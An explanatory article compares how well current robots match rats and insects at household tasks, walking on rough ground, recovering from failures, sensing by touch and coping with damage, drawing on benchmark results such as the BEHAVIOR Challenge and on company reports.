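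Only about 400 hours of the recordings came from wheeled robots doing housework in about 100 homes. In the first stage of training, 97.6 percent of the examples came from other sources, including robot arms fixed to tables, laboratory robots, and captioned pictures.

### New homes

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes it had never seen. The robot had to put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, and most attempts took two to five minutes. They report that it succeeded consistently, but their scores give partial credit, so a robot that moves two of the four dishes into the sink gets about 50 percent.

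Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), the company's own summary, reports a test in two unfamiliar kitchens. The robot faced five objects and had to put the one named in the instruction into a drawer or the sink. It succeeded 83 percent of the time with familiar types of object and 94 percent with new types, such as a funnel and safety goggles. The success rate was probably higher with new types because they only had to go into the drawer, whereas the familiar ones were also tested with the sink.

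Much of this ability came from the other sources of data. Success with new types of object fell from 94 to 74 percent when the developers left out the pictures and text from the web, and to 31 percent when they left out the data from fixed robot arms in other homes.

The researchers also varied the number of places in the wheeled robots' recordings from 3 to 104, while keeping the amount of data the same. They tested the trained robots in mock homes on four tasks, including making a bed. Performance generally improved with more places. A robot trained on recordings from 104 places did about as well as one trained in the test homes.

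The training data included all four tasks, so only the homes were new. A rat in a new place also mostly does things it has done before, so for a comparison with a rat, it matters less than it might seem that the tasks were familiar.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that a later model can combine skills to use unfamiliar kitchen appliances. The model also got a robot to fold laundry without any recordings of that robot doing so. Google's Gemini Robotics models (2025) take a similar approach, starting from the language model Gemini. Version 1.5 reasons in words before moving the robot, and Google reported that skills learned on one kind of robot carried over to others. The companies ran these tests themselves, on tasks they chose, so the results are a poor basis for comparing one company's robots with another's.

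### Shared tests

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) compared robot policies in many real places. Evaluators at seven academic institutions used the same kind of robot arm but chose their own tasks and surroundings. They compared two policies at a time without knowing which was which. The ranking of seven policies from more than 600 of these paired trials was more accurate than rankings from conventional tests at a single site. But a ranking shows only which policies are better than others, so even the best of the seven could perform badly.

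The BEHAVIOR Challenge gives absolute scores, though only in simulation. Its 2026 edition has 100 household tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, in seven virtual homes. The robot has wheels, two arms and three cameras. For each task, the organisers supply 200 recordings of people steering the robot. The main score gives credit for each part of the goal that the robot achieves, and a second score counts only fully completed tasks. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, give the results on test cases that the teams had not seen:

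| Year and team | Number of tasks | Average score with partial credit | Fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, Robot Learning Collective (1st) | 50 | 26.0% | 12.4% |
| 2026, The North Star (1st) | 100 | 68.3% | 48.2% |
| 2026, IF1001 (2nd) | 100 | 61.5% | 41.2% |
| 2026, Cyber (3rd) | 100 | 59.6% | 39.6% |

Progress has been fast. BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* for 2025 lists a Huawei team, also called The North Star, in fourth place with 7.6 percent of tasks completed. The 2026 robots were allowed one and a half times as long as a person steering the robot took on average, down from twice as long in 2025. In the team's tests, He and colleagues' system, IF1001, completed 43.8 percent of the 50 new tasks and 38.1 percent of the old ones, so the new tasks may have been slightly easier. But even 38.1 percent is more than three times the share of old tasks that the 2025 winner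 completed in similar tests.

He and his colleagues also counted the test cases that any version of their system had ever completed, which came to 79.5 percent. They say this is not an estimate of how a robot would do on a given day. It does suggest that much of the remaining problem is reliability.

BEHAVIOR's scores are limited evidence of how robots cope in unfamiliar places, because all seven homes also appear in the training recordings and only the arrangement of things inside them changes. The winner therefore failed about half its tasks in homes that its developers could have trained it on.

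Results with real robots are mixed as well. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) compares policies on 12 tabletop tasks, with a separate policy trained for each task on 200 examples. The team's best design completed 58 percent of trials, compared with 27 percent for π0.5. The team had an interest in its own design doing well, but that design still unpacked a parcel in only 5 of 20 attempts.

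### A language model that practises housework

Language models not specially trained to control robots can now do some of these tasks too. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, let GPT-6 Astra practise BEHAVIOR tasks before the test. It could save the scene just before a difficult step and retry the step from there. It also studied recordings of people and wrote instructions for later copies of itself, without any change to its weights.

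In the test, Astra used images from the robot's cameras to choose goals, such as a new position for the gripper, and a conventional program worked out how to move the joints. On 14 tasks it averaged 64 percent with partial credit, compared with 11 percent for the team's trained policy. Part of the gap arose because the team picked tasks on which its policy was weak. He and colleagues describe another system based on GPT-6 Astra that completed 37 percent of all 100 tasks with one attempt at each, close to the results of the leading specialised systems.

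However, the simulation stops while Astra is computing. A typical attempt in Larchenko and colleagues' test took about 17 times as long as the simulated events and cost tens of dollars. The other system took more than 400 minutes per task, including preparation.

### Walking on rough ground

Robots have come much closer to matching animals at walking. In 2022 Takahiro Miki and colleagues at ETH Zurich reported that ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog, completed a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike over roots, rocks and steep slopes. The robot finished without falling in 78 minutes, two more than the time recommended for people.

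The researchers had trained the robot by reinforcement learning in simulation, on many kinds of artificial ground. They first trained a "teacher" network that was given the exact shape and slipperiness of the ground. A second network learned to copy the teacher's movements using only what a real robot can sense. Tall grass can look like a solid step to a robot, and soft snow can look like firm ground, so the researchers corrupted the second network's picture of the ground during training. It learned to rely on signals from the legs when that picture was misleading.

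Other four-legged robots have since learned to jump across gaps and climb onto boxes taller than themselves. On paths and stairs, the best of them may well be steadier than some animals. But ANYmal's network only follows commands about speed and direction, so a person or another program has to choose the route. A rat can also climb pipes, swim and squeeze through holes not much wider than its head. A robot would need a different body as well as a better network to do all of this.

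For their size, insects are hard to match on rough ground. Cockroaches can run over obstacles up to about three times their hip height without slowing much. They do this largely without planning each step, because their springy legs and low bodies absorb many of the bumps. A robot with stiffer legs has to rely more on its controller to handle the bumps.

### What goes wrong

Larchenko and colleagues labelled the causes of failure on ten BEHAVIOR tasks, using their winning policy from 2025 and its successor. Where a failure had more than one cause, they divided it equally between them:

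| Cause | Failures in 2025 | Failures in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Could not pick up or place something accurately | 29.8 | 32.2 |
| Did things in the wrong order | 13.0 | 6.7 |
| Fell over | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Got stuck | 2.8 | 0 |

The policy completed 36 percent of these tasks in 2026, up from 20 percent, but it seems no better at handling objects. Larchenko and colleagues point out that it now reaches difficult steps it would never have reached before, so it has more chances to fumble.

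In the organisers' recordings, people completed every BEHAVIOR task by steering the same simulated robot, so its body can do them all. Most of the failures must therefore come from the control program or from what the robot can sense. The drop in falls supports this, because it came after a change that left the body the same but stopped the control program from bending the torso into positions the people had never used.

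The robot's body still makes some steps harder than they need to be. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*, the 2025 winners' report, notes that the tasks the robot never completed usually contained either a long sequence that had to be followed exactly or one very delicate step, at which people steering the robot often failed too.

### New objects and new layouts

π0.5's score of 94 percent suggests that new objects are no longer a major obstacle, at least if the robot only has to pick them up. Black and colleagues found that unfamiliar drawer handles still caused trouble, and that some cabinets were physically hard for the robot to open, which is a fault of the hardware. Rats notice new objects readily. In a standard laboratory test, a rat explores two objects, the experimenter later replaces one of them, and the rat spends longer sniffing the new one. This measures recognition,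 though, and says little about how well a rat could handle the thing.

Small changes in layout can still make a robot fail. Larchenko and colleagues' policy scored 76 percent at cooking bacon in 2025 and zero in 2026. In seven of the ten test cases, the bacon was on a lower shelf of the fridge, about 41 centimetres below its position in all the training recordings. The policy also failed the other three cases, so the shelf can't be the whole explanation. GPT-6 Astra coped somewhat better with change, succeeding on 8 of 17 first attempts at a new arrangement of a task it had practised.

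*HomeLoop* (2026) tests performance in whole new homes, again in simulation. The language model Gemma passed 42 percent of 174 combinations of task and home across ten new homes. If it had done as well as on the same tasks in the main house, it would have passed 60 percent. The 60 percent figure is rough because it relies on a single result for each task, and Gemma had passed only 11 tasks in the main house. It failed nine of those 11 in at least one of the new homes.

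Learning a new layout is among the best-measured abilities of rodents, through maze experiments such as Tolman and Honzik's with rats and Rosenberg and colleagues' with mice. Most general robot policies have no comparable memory for places. Black and colleagues say that π0.5 would need more memory to move between rooms or remember where things are kept. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a memory system for tasks longer than ten minutes, which is still much shorter than the time a rat is active each night.

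### Mishaps and long tasks

Long tasks are hard partly because of simple arithmetic. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that went through several doors, cleared a blocked doorway and moved furniture to find a hidden object, in under eight minutes. Its developers worked out that even if each part succeeded 90 percent of the time, the whole run would succeed less than half the time. Seven such parts are enough:

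0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

A robot that noticed each failure and tried again, with the same chance of success, would do far better:

(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9)⁷ ≈ 0.93

When a robot fails at a step and tries again, it often fails for the same reason. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* tested this on a real coffee-making robot. After the robot had failed to grasp the filter and backed away, its ordinary policy succeeded in 14 of 100 attempts at one step and 8 of 100 at another. With a 14 percent chance of success on the second try, the seven-part run would succeed about 53 percent of the time, hardly better than with no second try.

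The same team added a small network, trained on recordings of corrections, that took the failed attempt into account. This raised the results to 94 and 82 out of 100. Robots can therefore learn to recover from failures, but this experiment covered two known steps in one task, and a rat's mishaps are more varied.

A 2026 policy from Larchenko and colleagues picked up a beetroot it had dropped and carried on, although the recordings it was trained on contained almost no examples of recovery. They think training on 100 different tasks gave it more movements to fall back on.

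Researchers have also measured how clumsy rats are. In one common test, they count how many reaches a rat needs to get a single food pellet through a slot. Even trained rats often miss, but they usually reach again. Rats can also learn long sequences of actions. In 1963 Rosemary Pierrel and Gregor Sherman of Brown University described Barnabus, a rat that climbed a spiral staircase, crossed a drawbridge, climbed a ladder, pulled in a toy car and pedalled it through a tunnel, among other things, before pressing a lever for food. They had trained the last step first and worked backwards. Barnabus was a single, expertly trained rat, so his performance is weak evidence of how reliably rats in general manage long tasks, and nobody has given rats and robots the same long task.

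### Touch

Experiments since 1990 have shown that rats can use their whiskers to tell a smooth surface from one with grooves less than a tenth of a millimetre apart. Robots in the BEHAVIOR Challenge get images, distances and their joint positions but no touch data, so GPT-6 Astra had to judge from the cameras and finger positions whether it was holding anything. Black and colleagues mention a related problem, in which the robot's arm hid the spill it was supposed to wipe up.

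This is partly a hardware problem, since most robots have few touch sensors and only two stiff fingers on each hand. Better sensors exist, but developers who added them would also have to collect new recordings, because most of those used to train general policies contain no touch data.

The shortage may help explain why different systems fail at the same points. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) gives the example of a BEHAVIOR task in which the robot clears up branches and twigs. All eight recorded failures happened while putting the first branch into the bin. A branch is awkward to hold, and a person would adjust their grip by feel without thinking about it.

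### Damage and days without help

Animals keep going with damaged bodies. Insects that lose a leg change the way they walk almost immediately, as researchers have measured in cockroaches and stick insects. Bumblebees keep foraging even though their wings fray with use and never heal. Rats with an injured nerve in a hind leg also keep walking, and researchers routinely use their footprints to measure recovery.

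Robots can adapt to some kinds of damage. In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues described a six-legged robot that learned to walk again within two minutes of losing a leg. Before the damage, a computer had simulated thousands of different ways of walking. The damaged robot tried one that had done well in simulation, used the result to update its predictions for similar ones, and continued until it found one that worked. This compares fairly well with an insect, though insects adapt faster. Researchers have not run a comparable shared test on the general policies that control housework robots. Ordinary robots also can't regrow nerves, and better control won't give them that ability.

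Robots and rats may differ most in their ability to keep going for days without help, which is also where there are the fewest measurements. Field biologists estimate how long wild rats survive by trapping and marking them. Most die within a year, but until then nobody rescues them when they get stuck. The equivalent measure for a robot would be the average time between human interventions in an unfamiliar place, but none of the shared tests measures this. BEHAVIOR attempts last minutes, and the simulator starts each one with a fresh scene and an undamaged robot.

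A partner of Physical Intelligence already operates robots that fold laundry for customers in homes and laundromats, but remote specialists still step in when necessary. Four-legged robots patrol some factories for weeks and recharge themselves at a docking station. They follow routes that people have set up, and a technician replaces worn parts.
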